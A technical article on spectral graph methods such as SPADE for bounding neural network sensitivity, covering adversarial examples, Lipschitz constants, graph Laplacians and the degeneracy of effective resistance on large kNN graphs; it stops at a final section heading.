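# Spectral graph methods for bounding neural network sensitivity to input perturbations

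## Sensitivity, adversarial examples and graph Laplacians

Spectral graph methods for bounding neural network sensitivity estimate how strongly a trained network can magnify small differences between its inputs. They represent a dataset and the network's outputs on it as graphs that connect similar samples, then compute the estimate from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of each graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph. They are part of research on robustness, which studies whether a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. *SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, a score that requires only a model's inputs and outputs.

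### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model err. A network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after a change too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio and coauthors showed that small malicious changes could evade support vector machines and neural networks, and Christian Szegedy and coauthors found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name. Finding such a change takes little computation, but random noise of the same size rarely has the same effect. A model can therefore do well on noisy test data and still fail badly against an attacker.

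"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change to an input that an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. For a perturbation δ with d entries, the p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. With p = ∞, it is the size of the largest single entry, so an attack may alter every pixel of an image by up to ε. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that p = ∞ gives small changes to all features, while p = 1 gives sparse changes that may affect only one feature. A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if it gives every input within ε of x the same label as x, even if that label is wrong.

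Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem. Let ℓ(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with parameters θ does worse on input x with true label y. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the p = ∞ norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₜ, y))).

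The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

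Adversarial training is training a model on inputs perturbed during training to raise its loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch to approximate the inner maximum, then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. Their best network for MNIST (handwritten digits) kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), accuracy was 46%. Larger networks gained more from the procedure than small ones.

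These methods do not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues note that PGD may miss the true maximum, in which case training minimizes a value below the worst-case loss. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reported that the protection holds mainly against the type of attack used in training. Checking a network exactly is possible in principle, but it is NP-complete for standard networks with ReLU activations (functions that replace negative numbers with zero) and takes too much computation for networks of useful size. Researchers are therefore interested in a quantity that describes the model itself and does not depend on any particular attack.

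### Lipschitz constants and safe radii

The usual quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs. If f is the function from inputs to class scores, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The local version considers only inputs near one point. The definition applies to scores rather than labels because labels jump at a decision boundary, where no finite K can satisfy it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, the constant equals the largest norm of the gradient, which is the function's steepest slope.

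A local constant and a classification margin together give a safe radius. Suppose the model predicts class c at x and beats class j by the margin m = f_c(x) − f_j(x). Let K be the local Lipschitz constant of the difference f_c − f_j within distance R of x. Then for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R,

f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ m − K‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/K.

Suppose the score of class c exceeds that of class j by a margin m, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant K within distance R of the input. Then no perturbation smaller than both m/K and R can make class j overtake class c. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 4, the safe radius is 0.5, provided R is at least 0.5. The smallest such radius over all rival classes is safe for the whole classifier. Hein and Andriushchenko proved the result in this local form and showed that for a linear classifier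 no larger radius would be safe.

A global constant also works, but it usually gives a smaller radius. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that an ideal robust classifier is almost flat inside each class and steep only between classes. The steep regions determine the global constant, which is then applied even to inputs far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones, which made the safe radii up to eight times larger. Whether local or global, K has to be a true upper bound, because an estimate below the real constant can produce a radius that is too large to be safe.

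### Two meanings of "spectral"

Computing the Lipschitz constant K of a deep network exactly is hard, so a common approach is to bound it layer by layer. A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. ReLU activations have Lipschitz constant 1. K is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on K.

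The product can greatly overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, if one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2 and the bound is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which derives its constants from these same norms, calls a certifier vacuous in the extreme case where it certifies no input. One remedy is to build networks whose layers all have constant 1 by design and to train them for large margins. Computing a safe radius then takes a single run of the network. This approach is hard to apply to attention layers, the core of modern language models, because in their standard form they have no finite Lipschitz constant. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer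 certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In spectral graph methods, "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a graph whose nodes are data samples, and these are computed without the network's weight matrices. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms gives a sensitivity bound that holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike real data. A graph eigenvalue depends on which samples are in the graph and how they are connected. It concerns distances among those samples and does not by itself give a safe radius around an image.

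In exchange, the graph methods need less access to the model. PGD and the layer-by-layer bound require white-box access, meaning the network's weights and gradients. SPADE needs only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, because it builds its graphs from input and output vectors. It could therefore score a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Cheng and colleagues contrast their score with CLEVER, a 2018 method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients and so has to backpropagate through the network. Attackers without the weights can also craft adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target. These transfer attacks are weaker. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 64% accuracy against them, compared with 46% under white-box attack.

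### The graph Laplacian

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Each edge between nodes i and j carries a positive weight wᵢⱼ, the same in both directions, and wᵢⱼ = 0 means that there is no edge. The adjacency matrix A holds these weights. The degree of node i is the sum of the weights on its edges, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, and the degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

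L = D − A.

Von Luxburg (2007) warns in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* that authors use "graph Laplacian" for different matrices. Some rescale L by the degrees and call the result the normalized Laplacian. SPADE uses the unnormalized Laplacian, D − A.

For a small example, take four samples in a row, with edges of weight 1 between samples 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The two end nodes have degree 1 and the two middle nodes have degree 2, so the Laplacian is

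```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

Now give each node i a number vᵢ and collect the numbers in a vector v. Multiplying out, with v′ for the transpose of v,

v′Lv = v′Dv − v′Av = Σᵢ dᵢvᵢ² − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Each degree is a sum of edge weights, so an edge between i and j adds wᵢⱼvᵢ² + wᵢⱼvⱼ² to the first sum. The same edge appears twice in the double sum, once in each direction, and subtracts 2wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ. What remains for each edge is a perfect square:

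v′Lv = Σ over edges {i, j} of wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)².

v′Lv adds up the squared differences of v across the edges. The MMIDS textbook's *Spectral properties of the Laplacian matrix* describes it as a measure of smoothness, because the sum is small when adjacent nodes have close values. If v holds one output of a network on each sample, and the edges join similar inputs, a large v′Lv means the network gives different answers to similar inputs.

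The sum is never negative, so L has no negative eigenvalues. It is zero when v is constant, so the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. In a connected graph, where a path of edges links any two nodes, only constant vectors make the sum zero, because values must agree across every edge and therefore along every path. A graph with several separate pieces has one zero eigenvalue per piece.

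The identity also explains why low eigenvectors vary slowly over the graph. If v is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, then Lv = λv and v′Lv = λ. The eigenvalue is exactly the sum of squared differences across edges. For the four samples in a row:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector, samples 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 |
| 2.00 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 |
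| 3.41 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 |

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.59 changes steadily from one end of the row to the other, while the one with eigenvalue 3.41 changes sign at every step. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) start from this contrast in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*. The second eigenvector gives neighbouring nodes similar values, just as a robust feature should give nearby inputs similar values. This similarity can be made into a theorem only if the graph's edges reflect the distance that limits the attacker.

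### The Rayleigh quotient and the Courant-Fischer theorem

Scaling v up makes v′Lv larger without making v any rougher. Dividing by the squared length of v removes that effect and gives the Rayleigh quotient:

R(v) = v′Lv / v′v, for v ≠ 0.

The eigenvalues in increasing order are 0 = λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λₙ, and v is a combination of the corresponding perpendicular unit eigenvectors with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. Then R(v) = Σ λᵢcᵢ² / Σ cᵢ², a weighted average of the eigenvalues. This average is at most λₙ and equals λₙ when v is the top eigenvector, so λₙ is the maximum of R. Restricting v to vectors whose entries sum to zero rules out the constant eigenvector, so the minimum of R becomes λ₂.

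The Courant-Fischer theorem extends this to every eigenvalue in between:

λₖ = min over subspaces U of dimension k of [ max over nonzero v in U of R(v) ].

The k-th smallest eigenvalue, λₖ, is the quotient of the roughest vector in a k-dimensional subspace, when the subspace is chosen to make that vector as smooth as possible. The span of the first k eigenvectors achieves λₖ. No k-dimensional subspace gives a smaller value, because each one shares a nonzero vector with the span of eigenvectors k to n, where R is at least λₖ. The MMIDS textbook's *Variational characterization of eigenvalues* proves the theorem with the eigenvalues numbered from the largest, which changes the dimensions in the formula. Cheng and colleagues print the formula as above but mistakenly describe λₖ as the k-th largest eigenvalue.

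Eigenvalues are useful for bounding sensitivity because the largest one is the worst case, or maximum, of the Rayleigh quotient over all nonzero vectors, and a computer can find it without trying every vector. If we replace v′v in the denominator with the quadratic form of a second graph, the quotient compares the two graphs, and its maximum is a generalized eigenvalue.

Researchers have used the graph Laplacian against adversarial examples in three ways. Cheng and colleagues measure a trained model's sensitivity by comparing the Laplacian of a graph of its inputs with that of a graph of its outputs. They measure the distance between two samples by effective resistance, which treats every edge as an electrical resistor. Another approach adds a term v′Lv to the training loss, where v is the network's outputs, which penalizes different outputs on neighbouring samples. Garg and colleagues compute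 the Laplacian eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues for a graph of the data, and give their values to a classifier in place of the raw inputs.

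## Building a graph from data and measuring distance on it

A dataset is a list of vectors with no edges. Before comparing a graph of a network's inputs with a graph of its outputs, the analyst must choose which samples count as neighbours and how to measure the distance between samples that are not neighbours. Both choices affect every score computed afterwards.

### From images to a kNN graph

Cheng and colleagues give the input graph and the output graph the same nodes, one for each sample. For the input graph, they represent each sample by its pixel values, so a 28 × 28 MNIST image becomes a vector of 784 numbers and a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image in three colours becomes a vector of 3,072. For the output graph, they run the network once on each image and record the ten class scores just before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax pushes confident predictions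 towards 0 and 1, so it would hide much of the difference between two confident outputs.

A kNN graph joins each sample to its k nearest neighbours, usually by Euclidean distance. This relation is not always mutual, since an unusual image has k nearest neighbours but may not be among the k nearest neighbours of any other image. An undirected graph therefore needs a rule for one-sided cases, and *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (von Luxburg, Radl and Hein, 2010) defines two such rules. The symmetric kNN graph joins two samples if either is among the other's k nearest, so every node has at least k edges. The mutual kNN graph joins them only if each is among the other's k nearest, so every node has at most k edges.

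An exact neighbour search compares every pair of samples, so its running time grows as N² for N samples. For 60,000 images, that is about 1.8 billion pairs. Cheng and colleagues point to an approximate search that organizes the samples in a layered index and takes time of order N log N. It can miss some true neighbours, but it is practical for datasets with millions of samples.

Their edges are unweighted, meaning that every edge has weight 1. The graph then records who the neighbours are and discards how far away they are. An outlier gets its k edges however remote it is. Scale disappears too: multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten but leaves its output graph exactly the same. Distances on such a graph are relative to how the outputs are spread, and do not come in the units of the class scores. A common weighted alternative is the Gaussian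 weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / h²),

which falls from 1 towards 0 as two samples move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth h.

Cheng and colleagues used k = 10 for the MNIST training set, k = 100 for the CIFAR-10 training set, and values from 10 to 20 for the test sets. A large k can create shortcuts, which are edges between samples that are close in pixel space but far apart along the data manifold. For this reason, Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, advise keeping k small in practice. However, a small k can break the graph into pieces. For randomly drawn points, the number of neighbours must grow at least as fast as log N to keep the graph connected. The natural logarithm of 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, is about 11, which is close to the k = 10 used there.

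Connectedness matters because no current flows between separate pieces of a graph, so the effective resistance between them is infinite. The eigenvalue comparison also fails, because a disconnected output graph has extra zero eigenvalues, which can make a ratio with its quadratic form in the denominator undefined or infinite. Cheng and colleagues chose k, the number of neighbours, to keep both graphs connected. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained at the two largest perturbation radii, 4 and 8, the output graphs were still disconnected with 10 and 20 neighbours, and they left those networks out. The choice of k also affects how well the resulting scores rank models.

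### Convergence to the manifold's Laplace operator

A kNN graph is meant to stand in for the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which researchers assume that real data lie. Mathematicians have made this precise through the Laplace operator. On a flat surface, it adds up the second derivatives of a function f, and the result reflects how f at a point differs from its average close by. The Laplace-Beltrami operator is the version for curved surfaces. The graph Laplacian makes a similar comparison between a node and its neighbours:

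(Lf)ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ).

Pointwise convergence means that Lf, suitably rescaled, approaches the Laplace operator applied to f for any fixed smooth function f. Spectral convergence means that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors approach those of the operator, which is closer to what a spectral method needs. The theorems typically assume the following:

- The samples are independent draws from one probability density p on a smooth, compact manifold.
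- The density stays between two positive bounds, so no part of the manifold is empty and none is infinitely crowded.
- As the number of samples n grows, k grows too, but k/n shrinks to zero.

*Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs* (2019) proves that, with the best choice of neighbourhood size, eigenvalues and eigenvectors converge at n^(−1/(m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of samples and m is the dimension of the manifold. This is slow unless m is very small. With m = 10, halving the error takes about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times as many samples. *Error estimates for spectral convergence of the graph Laplacian* (2018) covers the unnormalized Laplacian, which SPADE uses, as well as the rescaled versions.

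Many of these results concern ε-graphs, which join all pairs of points within a fixed distance ε, a neighbourhood radius unrelated to the perturbation radius. *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators* (2025) reports that earlier work established spectral rates for these graphs, at least for m ≥ 3, at radii down to about (log n / n)^(1/m), where the graph is barely connected.

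kNN graphs have a different limit because their neighbourhoods shrink where data are dense. *Graph Laplacians on Shared Nearest Neighbor graphs* (2023) gives the operator, which kNN graphs have in common with graphs built from shared neighbours:

Δf = −(1 / 2p) · div(p^(1−2/m) ∇f).

Here ∇f is the gradient of f along the manifold and div is the divergence. The corresponding measure of roughness is the integral of p^(1−2/m)|∇f|², so for m above 2, a gradient of a given size contributes more where samples are dense. The Laplacian of a kNN graph therefore depends on the sampling as well as the shape of the manifold. Two datasets from the same manifold lead to different operators if one has many more images of some classes.

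The condition on the number of neighbours, k, is harder to satisfy. The same work assumes that k is much larger than (log n)^(m/(m+4)) · n^(4/(m+4)) and much smaller than n. For 60,000 samples and m = 10, the lower limit is about 128, ignoring constants. Cheng and colleagues use values of 10 to 100, all below this limit.

*Strong uniform convergence of Laplacians of random geometric and directed kNN graphs* (2022) shows where the error comes from. For a manifold of dimension m, the largest pointwise error is at most a constant times

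√(log(n/k)) · (n/k)^(1/m) / √k + (k/n)^(1/m).

The first term comes from random noise, which is larger when averaging over few neighbours. The second comes from the width of the neighbourhood, which blurs detail. With n = 60,000 and m = 10, the terms are about 2.2 and 0.4 at k = 10, and 0.5 and 0.5 at k = 100. These are not error estimates, because the constant is unknown, but neither term is small. Convergence is a reason to use the construction, but at these sample sizes it does not guarantee that a particular graph is accurate.

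The agreement is also better for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Kohli and colleagues show that these are robust to noise in the data, while eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues tend to vary in directions that point off the manifold. A method that uses only the lowest part of the spectrum therefore has stronger theoretical support than one that uses all of it.

### Shortest paths and effective resistance

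The natural distance on a graph is the length of the shortest path, which on an unweighted graph is the smallest number of edges between two nodes. It approximates the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route along the manifold. Finding it for every pair of points in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, which is why Cheng and colleagues turned to effective resistance. Shortest-path distance is also fragile. Rola (2026) notes in *EntroPath* that a single false edge between distant regions can corrupt the distances, because many shortest paths will then run through it.

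Effective resistance takes every path between two nodes into account. Each edge of weight w acts as a resistor with resistance 1/w, so heavier edges conduct better. The effective resistance R(p, q) is the voltage difference between nodes p and q when one unit of current enters at p and leaves at q. More paths between p and q give the current more routes, which lowers the resistance.

The formula follows from two laws of electricity. Let vᵢ be the voltage at node i. By Ohm's law, the current from i to j is wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ). Summing over j gives the total current leaving node i, which is entry i of Lv. Since current cannot pile up at a node, this total must equal 1 at p, −1 at q and 0 everywhere else. Write e for the vector with those entries. Then

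Lv = e.

L has no inverse, because it sends every constant vector to zero. Its pseudoinverse L⁺ has the same eigenvectors, with each nonzero eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/λ and zero left at zero. One solution is v = L⁺e, and any other differs only by a constant that drops out of voltage differences. The resistance is therefore

R(p, q) = v_p − v_q = e′L⁺e.

Now let u₂, …, u_N be the perpendicular unit eigenvectors of a connected graph with nonzero eigenvalues λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_N. Writing L⁺ in terms of them gives

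R(p, q) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q))² / λᵢ, summed from i = 2 to N.

If each node p has coordinates u₂(p)/√λ₂, …, u_N(p)/√λ_N, the effective resistance between two nodes is the squared Euclidean distance between their points. A ratio of two resistances is therefore the square of a ratio of distances. The squared distance divides the contribution of each eigenvector uᵢ by λᵢ, so slowly varying eigenvectors get large weights and rapidly varying ones get small weights.

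On an unweighted graph, the resistance between two nodes equals their shortest-path distance when only one path connects them, and is smaller when there are more. Computing L⁺ exactly takes O(N³) time, which is too slow for 60,000 samples, but fast solvers for Laplacian systems can find individual resistances without computing L⁺.

### A four-sample example

If four inputs lie at the corners of a square, numbered 1 to 4 around it, each has the two adjacent corners as its nearest neighbours, so with k = 2 the mutual kNN graph is the cycle 1-2-3-4-1. If a network maps these inputs to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mutual kNN graph of the outputs, again with k = 2, is the path 1-2-3-4. Sample 1 has samples 2 and 3 as its nearest neighbours, but sample 3 has 2 and 4, so samples 1 and 3 get no edge, although the symmetric rule would have joined them.

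The network has torn samples 1 and 4 apart. On the input graph, current between them can take the direct edge, with resistance 1, or the route through 2 and 3, with resistance 3. For parallel routes the reciprocals add:

1/R = 1/1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so R(1, 4) = 3/4.

On the output graph, only the route through 2 and 3 remains, so R(1, 4) = 3.

| Pair | Shortest path, input | Resistance, input | Shortest path, output | Resistance, output |
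|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The output graph is a tree, so its resistance distances equal its shortest-path distances. The two differ on the input graph because current can flow both ways around the cycle.

The eigenvector formula gives the same values. The nonzero eigenvalues of the cycle are 2, 2 and 4, with eigenvectors (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2, (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. Each eigenvector contributes 1/4 to the distance between nodes 1 and 4, for a total of 3/4. The path, which is the row of four samples, has nonzero eigenvalues 0.59, 2.00 and 3.41. Their contributions to the distance between the same nodes are 2.91, 0 and 0.09, for a total of 3, so the slowly varying eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.59 supplies 97%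 of the distance.

### Resistance on large neighbourhood graphs

On large graphs the balance can shift the other way, until resistance contains almost no information about the shape of the data. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Getting lost in space*, proved this for random neighbourhood graphs. They worked with the commute distance, the average number of steps that a random walk takes to go from p to q and back. It equals the effective resistance multiplied by the sum of all degrees, so any result for one holds for the other. In large, well-connected neighbourhood graphs they found

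R(p, q) ≈ 1/d_p + 1/d_q,

where d_p and d_q are the degrees of the two nodes.

If p and q share no edge on an unweighted graph, joining all the other nodes with perfect conductors merges them into one node. Making part of a circuit conduct better never raises the effective resistance, so the merged circuit gives a lower bound on R(p, q). In the merged circuit, current leaves p through d_p parallel resistors, with a combined resistance of 1/d_p, and reaches q through d_q parallel resistors, with a combined resistance of 1/d_q. So R(p, q) is at least 1/d_p + 1/d_q. On the 4-cycle, the resistance between nodes 1 and 3 equals this bound, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

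The harder part is to show that the real circuit has only slightly more resistance than the merged one. So many routes connect the neighbours of p to the neighbours of q that current flows almost freely between them, and nearly all the resistance is in the edges that touch p and q. Similarly, the random walk takes so many steps before it comes near q that its starting point no longer matters, and only the number of edges leading into q affects how soon it arrives.

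For an unweighted kNN graph on samples from a region of dimension m, the theorem bounds the gap:

|k·R(p, q) − (k/d_p + k/d_q)| ≤ c/k when m > 3.

The bound holds with probability close to 1 when k is large compared with log n, provided that p and q are not near neighbours and lie away from the boundary of the region. In two dimensions the bound is c√n / k^(3/2), which shrinks only if k grows faster than the cube root of n (about 39 for 60,000 samples). Under these conditions, and with k/n also tending to zero, the degrees in a kNN graph approach k. Every resistance then approaches 2/k, so all samples that are not near neighbours end up equally far apart. In graphs whose degrees vary more, the node with the highest degree is every other node's nearest neighbour.

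Resistance distance is used mainly because two images from the same cluster should be closer than two from different clusters. It loses this property in the limit of large graphs. In *Hitting and Commute Times in Large Random Neighborhood Graphs*, von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2014) report that about 1,000 nodes are often enough to bring the distance close to its limit, and that the effect is stronger in high dimensions. They advise against using the raw distance even on graphs of moderate size.

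The resistance can be uninformative even when the Laplacian converges and its lowest eigenvectors, which reflect the manifold's overall shape, are accurate. This is because the resistance sums over all N − 1 nonconstant eigenvectors. In high dimensions, the thousands of rapidly varying eigenvectors together contribute more to this sum than the few slowly varying ones, even though each has a smaller weight.

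The theorem fails when the graph has a bottleneck, because all the current must pass through a few edges and their resistance then matters. The argument also fails when nodes have very few edges, and it does not cover grid-like graphs or others whose smallest degree stays constant as the graph grows.

### How much this matters at k = 10 to 100

The asymptotic theorem contains unknown constants, but von Luxburg and colleagues also proved a bound for any fixed, connected graph that is not bipartite. On an unweighted graph with smallest degree d_min, the relative difference between R(p, q) and 1/d_p + 1/d_q is at most

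(1/g + 2) / d_min,

where g is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the random walk's transition matrix. A small g means that the graph has a bottleneck or that the walk takes long to spread out.

For any graph with at least one missing edge, g is at most 1, so the bound is never below 3/d_min. The best it can guarantee is agreement within 30% when the smallest degree is 10, and within 3% when it is 100. For kNN graphs, g is also known to be at least a constant times (k/n)^(2/m). Setting that constant to 1 for illustration, with 60,000 samples and m = 10, the bound is about 77% at k = 10 and 6% at k = 100. By this rough calculation, resistances on the CIFAR-10 training graph could be almost entirely determined by degree, while at k = 10 the bound leaves room for real structure but does not show that it exists.

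The requirement that k be large compared with log n supports the same conclusion. For a test set of 10,000 images, log n is 9.2, so k = 10 is barely larger and k = 20 is about twice as large. For the CIFAR-10 training set, k = 100 is nine times log n.

Neighbouring pairs of samples matter most for sensitivity because an attacker makes small changes. In the merged circuit, two neighbours of degree 10 have resistance 2/11, or 0.182, compared with 0.200 for two nodes of the same degree without a shared edge. At degree 100, the values are 0.0198 and 0.0200. On a graph where the degeneracy is complete, the resistances of the closest and most distant pairs would therefore differ by about 9% at degree k = 10 and 1% at k = 100.

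The input graph is probably affected more than the output graph. Pixel data are high-dimensional, and a well-connected input graph satisfies the theorem's conditions more easily. A trained classifier pulls the classes apart, which creates bottlenecks in the output graph, and these keep the resistance informative. The disconnected CIFAR-10 output graphs are an extreme case. If this is right, a ratio of output resistance to input resistance mostly reflects the output graph. Cheng and colleagues do not report a comparison of the resistances on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 graphs with 1/d_p + 1/d_q, which would test this directly. Their score for a whole model is an eigenvalue computed from the two Laplacians, so it does not degenerate merely because individual resistances do, but it becomes harder to interpret as a limit on how far the network stretches meaningful distances.

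### Correcting the distance

One response is to keep the graph and change the distance. In *Getting lost in space*, von Luxburg and colleagues subtract the part that depends only on degree:

S(p, q) = R(p, q) − 1/d_p − 1/d_q.

The remainder S contains the contribution of the rest of the graph. On a graph without self-loops, adding 2w_pq/(d_p d_q) to S, where w_pq is the weight of the edge between p and q, gives the amplified commute distance. Its square root is a Euclidean distance, as with ordinary resistance. An earlier proposed correction multiplied each one-way travel time by the degree of the destination, but on large graphs this only makes all the distances approach the same constant. *Structure from Voltage* (Bhattacharjee, Cloninger and Freund, 2022) instead rescales the resistances as the graph grows, so that the limit again reflects the graph's structure.

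### Learning a weighted graph

Another response is to change the graph so that its resistances match distances in the data. *SAGMAN* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this while extending SPADE to graph neural networks, which take a graph as part of their input. The paper reports that plain kNN graphs failed to separate stable nodes from unstable ones, since the outputs of both groups changed equally when the input was perturbed. In both groups, the cosine similarity between outputs before and after was 0.89 under an attack that rewired edges and 0.96 under random noise. Degenerate resistances could produce this result, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

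Let X be a matrix with one row per node and M columns of features. The method looks for the weighted graph that maximizes

F = log det(Θ) − (1/M) · Tr(X′ΘX), with Θ = L + I/σ².

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I is the identity matrix, and the small term I/σ² makes Θ invertible. Up to constants, F is the log-likelihood of the data under a Gaussian model in which Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The parts of F pull in opposite directions:

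- Apart from a constant, Tr(X′ΘX) is the sum of w_pq‖X_p − X_q‖² over all edges. It penalizes heavy edges between samples that are far apart.
- log det(Θ) is the sum of log(λᵢ + 1/σ²) over the eigenvalues of L. It rewards a well-connected graph. Without it, the best graph would have no edges at all.

To see what the best graph looks like, change the weight of a single edge. As σ grows, the derivative of log det(Θ) with respect to w_pq becomes the effective resistance R(p, q). The derivative of the trace is the squared data distance D(p, q) = ‖X_p − X_q‖². Together,

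∂F/∂w_pq = R(p, q) − D(p, q)/M.

At the maximum, this derivative is zero for every edge with positive weight, so R(p, q) = D(p, q)/M. The resistance across each remaining edge is therefore proportional to the squared distance between its endpoints in the data, a property that large kNN graphs lose.

Solving the problem exactly takes many iterations, so SAGMAN uses a shortcut. It starts from a dense kNN graph with weights w_pq = 1/D(p, q) and prunes the edges with the smallest ratio

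ρ = R(p, q) / D(p, q) = w_pq · R(p, q).

A small ρ means that the two samples are far apart in the data but well connected by other routes, so the edge adds little. An edge that is the only route between two parts of the graph has ρ = 1. In the four-sample example, where every weight is 1, each edge of the cycle has ρ = 3/4 and each edge of the path has ρ = 1. Removing any edge of the cycle leaves a path, and the resistance between the removed edge's endpoints rises from 3/4 to 3.

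The same ratio appears in spectral sparsification, which replaces a dense graph with a sparse one while keeping v′Lv nearly the same for every vector v. Sparsification algorithms sample each edge with probability proportional to w_pq · R(p, q). Computing every resistance would be slow, so SAGMAN groups the nodes into clusters of limited resistance, thins the edges inside each cluster to a tree and keeps edges between clusters. The running time is close to linear in the size of the graph.

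Cheng and colleagues present pruning as equivalent to maximizing F, but the derivative shows only that lowering the weight of an edge with ρ below 1/M improves F, not that pruning reaches the maximum. The link to sparsification raises another problem, because a sparse graph that preserves v′Lv for every v also preserves the dense graph's resistances, including any degeneracy. Weighting the edges does not solve this on its own, since von Luxburg and colleagues extend their result to weighted kNN graphs. Any improvement must therefore come from pruning enough edges to change the resistances.

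Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. In the SPADE experiments, Cheng and colleagues built a sparsified kNN graph and used it to pick the ten most and ten least vulnerable test images. They then ran CLEVER on both groups to estimate how large a perturbation an attacker would need, expecting a smaller one for the more vulnerable group. This prediction held for all five MNIST networks but for only one of three CIFAR-10 networks. With a kNN graph built after principal component analysis, which compresses the pixels into fewer dimensions, the prediction also held for all five MNIST networks but for none of the CIFAR-10 networks.

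SAGMAN also shortens the eigenvector formula for resistance. It keeps only the terms with the smallest eigenvalues, which makes the computation affordable and produces the features X for the input graph. To check the approximation, Cheng and colleagues took 100 random pairs of nodes from Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, and correlated the shortened sum with the exact resistance:

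| Eigenvectors kept | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exact resistance | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The other experiments use 50 eigenvectors unless stated otherwise, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82 with exact resistance. The slow rise in correlation shows that a good part of the variation in resistance lies beyond the first few dozen eigenvectors, even on a sparse graph that the degeneracy theorem does not cover. On a large kNN graph, dropping the later terms could help because they obscure the overall shape. Correlation with exact resistance would then be the wrong target. The Cora check tests only the truncated sum on the original citation graph, not how well the pruned graph preserves distances.

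## Bounding a model's sensitivity with a generalized eigenvalue

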